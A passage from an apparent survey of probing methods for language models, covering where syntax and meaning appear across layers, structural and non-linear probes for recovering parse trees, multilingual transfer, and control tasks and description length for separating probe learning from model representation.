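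By varying the context lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. That is about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, so the ranking is far from arbitrary, but it can change a lot. One of the 196 rankings is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles, in that order. It still starts with the two syntactic tasks, but entities now come after semantic roles. The study didn't include parts of speech, so it didn't test their place at the bottom of the order.

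Whether to correct for context length depends on the question. Coreference links are long in ordinary text, so the uncorrected figure fairly shows how deep the network must be before a probe can resolve typical cases. It is poor evidence for the explanation suggested by the comparison with the classical pipeline, that coreference comes late because it is semantic. The correction is also incomplete, because context length measures only the spans. For example, "Toronto" is a single word, so its context length as an entity is 0, but a reader needs surrounding words such as "smoked" or "playoffs" to know that it refers to a team.

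### Syntax and meaning in a much larger model

All of these results come from masked models with 12 or 24 layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters, roughly 6,000 times as many as BERT-base. Most of its evidence comes from comparing vectors for whole sentences, without training a probe.

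They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same syntax (the same sequence of parts of speech) but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also generated an English paraphrase of each original sentence, which kept the meaning but changed the syntax. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care".

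Sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech can have different parse trees. "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She met the man with a beard" share a sequence, but "with a knife" describes the cutting, while "with a beard" describes the man. Acevedo and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that each sequence in their data tended to have one structure.

To compare the two sides of the pairs at a given layer, they looked at neighbours. Take an original sentence and find its nearest neighbour among the other originals. If the layer represents syntax, the partners of these two sentences should also be close to each other. Let $m_{AB}$ be the average rank that nearest neighbours in set $A$ have in set $B$, and $m_{BA}$ the same in the other direction. With $N$ sentences in each set, the similarity is

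$$1 - \frac{m_{AB} + m_{BA}}{N}.$$

If the sets are unrelated, nearest neighbours in one have an average rank of about $N/2$ in the other, so the similarity is about 0. If all the nearest neighbours match, both average ranks are 1 and the similarity is close to 1.

When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of the last six tokens, similarity between pairs with the same syntax stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Meaning therefore becomes prominent later than syntax, as in the pipeline, but syntax does not fade when meaning appears. This persistence is consistent with Li and Subramani's results for inflection, a simpler grammatical property, which their probes detected at every layer of 25 models.

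The test sentences partly explain the early part of these curves. Most words have a usual part of speech, so layer 0 already contains much of the information needed to match two sequences of tags. High similarity in the first layers is therefore weak evidence that the network has analysed the sentence. Paraphrases use partly different words in a different order, so their vectors have to start out dissimilar. The rise in their similarity in the central layers is more informative, because the network must have combined the words in some way to make the vectors more similar.

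Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove each kind of information. To estimate the syntactic part of a sentence's vector $X$, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of tags. The average, or centroid, should keep what these sentences share and cancel most of their meanings. To estimate the semantic part, they averaged the vectors of translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They then subtracted the part of $X$ that points in the direction of the centroid $C$:

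$$X \perp C = X - \frac{X \cdot C}{|C|^2}\, C.$$

Subtracting the syntactic centroid greatly reduced the similarity of pairs with the same syntax, and subtracting the semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. As a control, Acevedo and colleagues subtracted centroids that belonged to other sentences, which generally had a smaller effect. But in the middle layers of the syntax experiment with joined tokens, the wrong centroid also reduced similarity considerably, for reasons they leave open.

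Removing the semantic centroid left the similarity of same-syntax pairs largely intact, but removing the syntactic centroid clearly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that word positions, such as whether a noun comes before or after the verb, help determine meaning, so removing syntax also removes some meaning.

Their two additional tests gave different results. In one, a linear classifier had to identify a sentence's sequence of tags. In the other, they checked how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest matches. The table gives the best result at any layer.

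| Centroid removed | Accuracy on tag sequence | Paraphrase among top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic, same sentence | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic, same sentence | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic, random | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntactic, random | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here removing syntax makes it slightly easier to find the paraphrase. This is plausible, since a sentence and its paraphrase differ in grammar and may look more alike without it, but it conflicts with the drop in the neighbour measure. The table reports each figure from the best layer, so it could miss damage in the central layers. Both kinds of test support the separation of syntax and meaning, but the claim that meaning depends on syntax more than syntax depends on meaning rests on the neighbour measure.

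Acevedo and colleagues found broadly the same results in two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, although in Gemma the semantic phase came earlier and a dip followed it. All their sentences had ten words or fewer, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long-distance links that complicated the BERT results. The two centroids together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the central layers. The rest may include syntax and meaning that averaging misses, as well as non-linguistic information.

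### How often studies point to the middle layers

In their review, Graichen and colleagues found 56 studies that used probes to locate syntactic information. The studies most often located it in the middle layers. This can be consistent with the early gains in BERT-large, because the review recorded where probes performed best, and a property can be partly readable in an early layer but most readable in a later one. The studies also define "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so they agree less than the shared label suggests.

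Most of these studies describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but do not claim that it is absent elsewhere. Graichen and colleagues therefore favour a gradual account over a strict pipeline. In their view, information builds up and changes form in overlapping stages throughout the network. This account fits the persistence of syntax in DeepSeek-V3 and the scattered part-of-speech errors in the Dutch models better than a series of separate modules would.

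Of 147 studies that tested whether probes find syntax at all, 85% reported success. Graichen and colleagues caution that the true rate could be lower, because researchers may publish positive results more readily than negative ones. BERT and its variants dominate the literature, and 69% of all the articles in the review tested only English. The Dutch experiments extend the evidence to a close relative of English, but de Vries and colleagues left open the question of languages outside the Indo-European family.

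## Parse trees recovered from distances between word vectors

Edge probes only label words they are given. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a model's vectors also determine which words belong together, by looking for whole parse trees in the geometry of the vectors. Its *structural probe* gets one vector per word and no candidate pairs, and must arrange the words in space so that the distances between them match their distances in the parse tree.

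### The distance hypothesis

The distance between two words in a parse tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", for example, "store" and "was" are four links apart. Two words have a direct link exactly when their distance is 1, so the distances between all pairs of words determine the whole tree except the direction of its links.

The distances between raw vectors are unlikely to match, since the vectors also carry word meaning and much else that has nothing to do with grammar. Hewitt and Manning therefore allowed one linear transformation, the same for every sentence, that could pick out the syntactic part. A matrix $B$ turns each vector $h$ of $m$ numbers into a vector $Bh$ of $k$ numbers, and the probe measures the squared distance between the results:

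$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big) = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2.$$

The entries of $B$ are all that the probe learns. Training looks for the matrix that brings the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$ in hand-parsed sentences:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \Big|.$$

If two words are four links apart in the parse tree and the probe predicts a distance of 3.2, the pair adds 0.8 to the sum for its sentence. Dividing that sum by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the training loss.

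This test is demanding because the probe has to get the distance right for every pair of words, and a 20-word sentence has 190 pairs but only 19 links. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep neural network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse more accurately. A model that scores low could still contain syntactic information in a form other than these distances.

### Why squared distance suits trees

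Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues explained why mathematically in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). If three words in a chain, a–b–c, are placed at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the squared distances are 1 from a to b, 1 from b to c, and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ from a to c. These match the number of edges between the words in the tree, whereas the plain distance from a to c is only 1.41.

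Plain distance would also work for this chain if the three points lay on a straight line, but it fails when a word has three neighbours. In the sentence about the chef, "chef" has links to "The", "went" and "was". "The" is two links from both "went" and "was", so "chef" would have to lie halfway between "The" and each of them. That would put "went" and "was" at the same point, although they are also two links apart.

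With squared distances there is always a solution, because Pythagoras' theorem adds up the squares of steps taken at right angles. Coenen and colleagues prove that any tree of $n$ words fits exactly into $n-1$ dimensions. Put the root at the origin, give every link its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word one unit from its parent in the direction of their link. Two words that are $m$ links apart are then separated by $m$ perpendicular steps of length 1, so their squared distance is $m$. On the path from "was" to "store", the coordinates could be:

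- was: (0,0,0,0)
- chef: (1,0,0,0)
- went: (1,1,0,0)
- to: (1,1,1,0)
- store: (1,1,1,1)

The squared distance from "was" to "store" is 4, and from "chef" to "store" it is 3.

The directions only need to be approximately perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions nearly always are, so a tree built from random steps also has approximately the right squared distances. This makes it more plausible that a trained network could learn such an arrangement.

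Squared distances between BERT's word vectors only approximate distances in the parse tree. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the squared distances between words linked in the tree, which would all be 1 if the match were exact. The averages for different grammatical relations ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. Coenen and colleagues take this systematic variation as a sign that BERT's syntactic geometry contains more than the tree.

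### From distances to a tree with directions

To turn predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start from any word and keep adding the shortest link that reaches a new word until all the words are connected, which takes one link fewer than there are words.

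The *undirected unlabelled attachment score*, or UUAS, is the percentage of correct links that this tree recovers. The sentence about the chef has eleven words and ten links, so a predicted tree with eight of those links has a UUAS of 80. A second measure, the distance correlation, compares the rankings of the predicted and true distances between all pairs of words, including pairs with no direct link.

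Distances are the same in both directions, so they can't show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a separate depth probe, with its own matrix $B$, so that the squared length of each transformed vector, $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$, approximates the number of links between the word and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. In the example sentence, "was" is the root, at depth 0, and "chef" is at depth 1, so "chef" depends on "was".

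### Results for ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-parsed corpus. The table lists four baselines first: a chain that links each word to the next, ELMo's context-free layer 0, averages of the layer-0 vectors weighted toward nearby words, and the output of a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
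|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Averages of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

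Nearly half of all links in these sentences join neighbouring words, as the chain's score shows, so a UUAS of 50 is unimpressive. The random layer scores higher than the chain, but Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. ELMo's trained first layer is the same size as the random one but scores 17.2 points higher, which is the best evidence in the table that training on text produces the geometry. Finding the root is easier than it looks, since even context-free vectors give the correct root in more than half of the sentences.

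UUAS also varies by layer, peaking around layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and around layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large, then declining towards the top. Many studies likewise find that syntax is easiest to recover from the middle layers.

Hewitt and Manning also varied $k$, the number of dimensions that $B$ keeps. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 dimensions in all three models, whose full vectors have 768 or 1,024. Coenen and colleagues' construction can represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly in 64 dimensions, so the low number is compatible with the geometric account. But a matrix that reduces 1,024 numbers to 64 has about 65,000 adjustable entries, so control experiments are needed to find out how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning.

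Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses subject-verb agreement to illustrate how the distances could be useful. A verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, and the subject is closer to the verb in the parse tree than those nouns are. In four example sentences with a growing number of plural nouns in between, the probe kept the subject and verb close together, although it made some mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

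### A parser with the same matrix

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether probing needs its own training objective at all. They kept the matrix $B$ and the distance function, so that their model had exactly as many parameters as the structural probe, but trained it as a parser. For a sentence with the correct tree $t$, its loss is

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in t} d_B(w_i, w_j) \;-\; \min_{t'} \sum_{(i,j) \in t'} d_B(w_i, w_j),$$

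the total length of the correct tree minus that of the shortest possible tree. The loss is zero when the correct tree is itself the shortest one. The parser therefore doesn't need to know that "store" is four links from "was", provided that the linked pairs are close enough for the spanning tree to come out right.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with the parser on the final layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. But when they measured distances along the tree extracted from each model, the parser's correlation was higher by an average of only 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS, and therefore the parser.

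*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) argues that UUAS alone is not enough, because a model could score 100 by placing every linked pair of words close together and every other pair far apart, without representing distances longer than one link. The objection is fair if the aim is to test whether the vector space has the shape of a tree, as Hewitt and Manning set out to do. The parser is the better instrument for testing only whether the vectors contain enough information to find the links, and its higher score in English shows that the structural probe can underestimate that information considerably.

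It is less clear how much changing the objective helps in the middle layers. Chi and colleagues reached a UUAS of 80.1 for English from the middle of multilingual BERT. In a later study with the same design as Hall Maudslay and colleagues' experiment, the structural probe scored only 57.96 on the final layer. Other differences, such as the amount of training data, may explain part of this gap, but changing the objective can probably help more where the structural probe does badly. Neither objective separates grammar from word meaning. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) addressed this problem with nonsense words in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*

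### Non-linear and curved versions

That later study is White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*. They saw no reason why a network should store trees in a form that a linear transformation can extract. To test alternatives without a larger probe, they kept $B$ and replaced the distance with non-linear functions of the transformed vectors. The most successful was the radial-basis function,

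$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the distance levels off. It raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They also point out that the exponential resembles the formula for the weights in self-attention.

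But the square of this distance never exceeds 2, so it cannot match a path of four links, and training concentrates on words that are close together. White and colleagues suggest that this limit may partly explain why the distance correlation improved in only three of the six languages. The limit also offers a simpler explanation for the gain in UUAS, because Hall Maudslay and colleagues had already gained 11.1 points in English with a linear transformation by training for links instead of distances. A gain of 4.8 points from a function that favours nearby words is therefore weak evidence for non-linear encoding.

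Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, replaced Euclidean space with hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of words in a fully branching tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space has more room for the outer branches. Their probe projects the word vectors into a 64-dimensional hyperbolic ball and again matches the squared distances between them to distances in the parse tree.

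On layer 16 of BERT-large, the hyperbolic probe scored 85.9 and the Euclidean probe 81.7, and the distance correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The improvement was greatest for long sentences and long links. On ELMo's layer 0, the hyperbolic probe did slightly worse, 25.8 against 26.8. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe's gains depend on the vectors it is given. The result is reassuring, but their main comparison leaves out the random recurrent layer, the hardest of the original baselines. A probe that makes better use of the word order in randomly mixed vectors would also pass the ELMo layer 0 test.

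All these probes recover far more of the tree from BERT than the chain does, so the main finding holds across geometries. But the alternative geometries weaken any claim about the exact form in which BERT stores the tree. A Euclidean probe's score of 82 shows that a squared-distance arrangement is a good approximation, though another arrangement may be better.

### Shared trees across languages

Nothing in multilingual BERT's training requires it to represent the grammar of its 104 languages in the same way. Chi and colleagues trained structural probes for eleven of the languages, and the average UUAS was 76.8, compared with 52.9 for a copy of the network whose layers had random weights and 47.9 for the chain baseline. Czech had the highest score (83.7) and Chinese the lowest (66.3). The best layers were 7 and 8, and again 64 to 128 dimensions were enough.

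Chi and colleagues then tested each language with a probe trained only on the other ten. The average score fell to 70.4, so about 70% of the improvement over the better baseline remained. Much less remained for Chinese, which scored 51.3 against 44.2 for the chain. Related languages share many word pieces, which could explain some of the transfer, though Chi and colleagues note that transfer also occurs between languages that share few.

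French is a good test of whether the shared part is just word order, because its adjectives can come before or after the noun. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first found 84% of the links to French adjectives that come before the noun and 86% of the links to those that come after it. The probes had evidently not learned a rule such as "link the adjective to the next noun".

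Chi and colleagues also examined the type of each link, such as subject or object. The probe was never trained on these labels, so it can't have memorised the categories. They took the difference between the transformed vectors of a word and its dependent, $B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dep}})$, and plotted these differences in two dimensions. Links of the same type tended to cluster, and English and French examples fell into the same clusters. Some clusters differed from the linguists' categories. Adjectives before and after the noun formed separate groups, and so did definite and indefinite articles. However, the evidence is visual and depends on the plotting method, since another standard technique, principal component analysis, showed no clear pattern in two dimensions.

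### Adding the type and direction of a link

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, explicitly trained a probe to identify link types. Their *polar probe* uses a single matrix. As before, distances represent how far apart words are in the tree. Training also pushes the difference vectors of links to point the same way if the links share a type and to be perpendicular if they don't. The probe identifies a link's type by comparing its direction with the average direction for each type. If the vector points the opposite way, the type is the same but the head and dependent are swapped, so no separate depth probe is needed.

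They measured how well the angle between two links shows whether their types match, where 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the untransformed vectors 80%, and the structural probe 74%. Training on distances alone therefore made types harder to tell apart by angle than they were in the untransformed vectors. Some information about link type survives the structural probe's transformation, as Chi and colleagues' clusters show, but the probe does not make it clearer.

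Diego-Simón and colleagues also reported a stricter score, the percentage of links for which the probe finds the right words, type and direction. BERT-large scored 70.2, Llama-2-7B 62.9 and Mistral-7B 60.6, each peaking at layer 16. The two left-to-right models are far larger than BERT-large but score lower, perhaps because their vectors lack information from later words. UUAS was about the same as with the structural probe, and the probe worked best with 128 dimensions.

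The polar arrangement can't be an exact description, because its two requirements sometimes conflict. In "long thin book", both adjectives depend on "book" in the same way. If both links had length 1 and the same direction, "long" and "thin" would land on the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. The perpendicular construction avoids this by giving every link its own direction, but then links of the same type no longer share a direction. The probe's scores show that a compromise between the two requirements works reasonably well.

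### How trees build up across layers

A single UUAS per layer doesn't show which parts of the tree appear first. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) combined the structural probe with Tenney and colleagues' expected layer, and distinguished the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside smaller phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", the first group is "caused"–"concert" and "caused"–"stir", and the second includes "The"–"concert" and "major"–"stir".

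Someya and colleagues used 50,000 automatically parsed Wikipedia sentences, each with only one clause. In both sizes of BERT, they found that links inside phrases had lower expected layers than links to the main verb, whichever combination of phrases the sentence contained. They call this order a bottom-up derivation. In GPT-2, a left-to-right model, the two kinds of link appeared at about the same depth, so not all transformers show this order.

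The distance between words in a sentence could explain part of BERT's order, as it did for the tasks in the pipeline studies. "Major" is next to "stir", while "caused" is three words away. Links to the main verb are often long. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that structural probes are less accurate on words that are far apart.

Someya and colleagues also linked the timing to errors. They tested whether BERT assigned a higher probability to the correct version in pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes". When BERT-base failed, the links to the main verb tended to appear too early, and when BERT-large failed, they tended to appear too late. Someya and colleagues infer that there is an optimal range of layers for assembling the sentence. This inference needs more data, because BERT-base failed on only 16 of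 1,000 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the timing was off in opposite directions in the two models.

### Differences between constructions, and larger models

UUAS also averages over very different grammatical relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) calculated it separately for 42 relations in five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Probes were best at fixed multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries. These two had some of the longest links in Coenen and colleagues' measurements, but probes can still recover them because the spanning tree depends on which distances are shortest, not on whether they equal 1. Probes were among their worst at adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven", although these are about as frequent as passive auxiliaries.

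Besides distance, the probe's score was related to the variety of words that can serve as the head. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this variety with a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. In BERT-base, each additional bit of entropy was associated with a score about eight percentage points lower when distance was held constant. A fully abstract representation of "depends on" should work equally well for any head, so they see the effect as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. The effect could also come from the probe, which has to fit every head with one matrix.

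Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, extended the method to 13 left-to-right models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested whether the distances contain grammatical distinctions missing from the trees used to train the probe. Their test items were questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all three, the pronoun is one link from the verb "eat" or "ate", so a probe that reproduced the trees perfectly would give the same distance each time.

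Compared with the "see" question, the distance was longer in the "expect" question and shorter in the "think" question at most layers of all 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 against typical distances of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one, since the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate". The main verb's meaning does not explain the differences either, because "What did she expect he ate?" also gave a shorter distance than "What did she expect him to eat?"

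Chen and Chin base their explanation on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of phases, which holds that a sentence is built in chunks that close off one after another. They propose that the vectors for "he" and "ate" are drawn together because both words belong to the same completed chunk, a full clause with its own tense. A more ordinary explanation is that "he ate" is a typical subject and verb, with the usual case and tense, while "him eat" is not. To rule this out, Chen and Chin replaced the model's internal vector for the main verb with one from a different type of question, without changing the words. In 8 of the 13 models, distances changed in all the ways they had predicted.

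## Control experiments that separate the probe from the representation

A structural probe for BERT-large has about 65,000 parameters, and the Penn Treebank's training set has about 950,000 labelled words to fit them. A probe of that size can learn a lot from the labels alone. If the vector for "chef" identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "chef" is a noun and tag it correctly whether or not the language model has analysed the sentence.

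Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Comparing a trained network with a random one does not show how much of the result comes from the probe, because the probe can memorise words from both.

### Arbitrary labels for every word

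Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task, which they call a *control task*, that it can do only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawing tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Each word keeps its tag in every sentence, in both the training and test data, so "chef" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. Even a probe that memorised every training label could only guess the labels of test words that never occur in the training data.

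The control must give a word the same random label every time it occurs. If each occurrence got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, so the control could not test for memorisation.

The *selectivity* of a probe is the difference between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{linguistic}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for dependency links, where the probe has to pick out the word that a given word depends on. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table shows their results for ELMo's first layer. The simplest probe for links is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of vectors with a single matrix. The other probes have hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

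| Probe | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Links | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe for tags raises the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6 points, so nearly all of the extra capacity goes to memorising. The linear probe also memorises, since it learns 71% of the arbitrary labels. Choosing a probe is harder for links, because the larger probes memorise more but also find 3 to 5 points more of the real links. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about trees.

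Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tags, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. Dropout, the usual remedy at the time, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It did not reliably help, and selectivity fell from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two hidden layers.

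### A second look at ELMo's layers

Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's first layer predicts parts of speech slightly better than its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe likewise scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second. On the control task, however, it scored 71.2 on the first and 65.2 on the second, so the second layer is more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has a small lead because it is closer to layer 0, so a probe can recognise individual words in it more easily, and knowing the word helps greatly in guessing the tag.

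That explanation weakens the case for the first layer but adds little support for the second. A layer that lost information about word identity and gained none about grammar would also become more selective, because its control score would fall. For dependency links, selectivity does not consistently favour the second layer. With a bilinear probe, selectivity is nearly equal in the two layers (6.7 for the first and 6.2 for the second), while the probe is 5.2 points more accurate on the first.

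Researchers still use selectivity on newer models. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses it as the main measure for comparing layers, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that predict numbers instead of categories. In Li and Subramani's results for Russian, a linear probe halfway up Qwen2.5-1.5B had a selectivity of 0.68 for inflection, and a probe with a hidden layer had 0.58. The more powerful probe is again less selective, but the drop is much smaller than in ELMo. For the lexeme (the dictionary word behind a form, such as "walk" for "walked"), the linear probe's selectivity never rose much above 0.2 at any layer. This is probably due more to the task than to the model, because identifying lexemes requires knowing individual words, which makes the task very similar to its control.

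The selectivity control only catches memorised words, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is too generous in taking high selectivity to mean that the vectors encode the property. Belinkov notes that the control suits properties of words and that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. Probes can also take other shortcuts, which need different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning lead to success when an experimenter patches them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by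 an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different doubt about control tasks. It gets labels from the language model with a prompt instead of a classifier, and it scored 74.5% on arbitrary tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it would count as a poor probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks depend on the assumption that only the probe can learn arbitrary labels, which is doubtful when the network under study helps produce the answer.

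### Labels as a message

Accuracy measures a probe's final performance but not the effort needed to achieve it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two in a single number, the *description length*. Suppose Alice has a set of word vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the same vectors. The description length is the fewest bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels.

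Suppose there are 1,000 labels and four equally likely tags. Without any model, each label costs $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the message takes 2,000 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe that predicts tags from the vectors, a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. A label costs 1 bit at a probability of one half, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The whole message then costs

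$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A probe that had memorised all 1,000 labels would bring this sum close to zero, but Bob does not have the probe. Alice would have to send him everything it had memorised, so a fair count has to include the probe.

Voita and Titov count it in two ways. With the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights first and the labels second. If the weights take 150 bits and the labels another 350, the total is 500 bits, and the message is a quarter of its original length. Not every weight needs the same precision. Where many values would work about equally well, a rough one is enough and costs less. Formally,

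$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_\theta\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha).$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the codelength of the labels, calculated as before, for a probe with weights $\theta$. Alice and Bob agree on the distribution $\alpha$ over the weights beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution from $\alpha$. Minimising the total also prunes unnecessary units from the probe.

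With the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks, without ever sending the probe. She sends the first block uncompressed, and then both of them train the same probe on it, starting from the same random seed. Because their probes are identical, Alice can use hers to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The table shows this for the 1,000 labels with invented code lengths, once for real tags and once for arbitrary ones.

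| Labels | Bits per real tag | Cost | Bits per arbitrary tag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.55 | 310 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 1.0 | 600 |
| Total | | 500 | | 1,300 |

The real tags follow rules that the probe learns from the first few hundred examples, so most of the message takes few bits per tag. To learn arbitrary tags, the probe has to be trained on each word at least once, so the number of bits per tag falls slowly. Given enough data, both probes might reach the same accuracy, but the message lengths would still differ.

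Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo using the least selective tagging probe, which had two hidden layers. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
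| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones because an arbitrary label depends only on the word, while the real tag of "walk" depends on context, which layer 0 does not contain. Description length still separates the two tasks correctly, since the arbitrary labels take well over 1.5 times as many bits as the real tags. At layer 1, the variational method pruned the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but to only 272 and 260 for the arbitrary labels.

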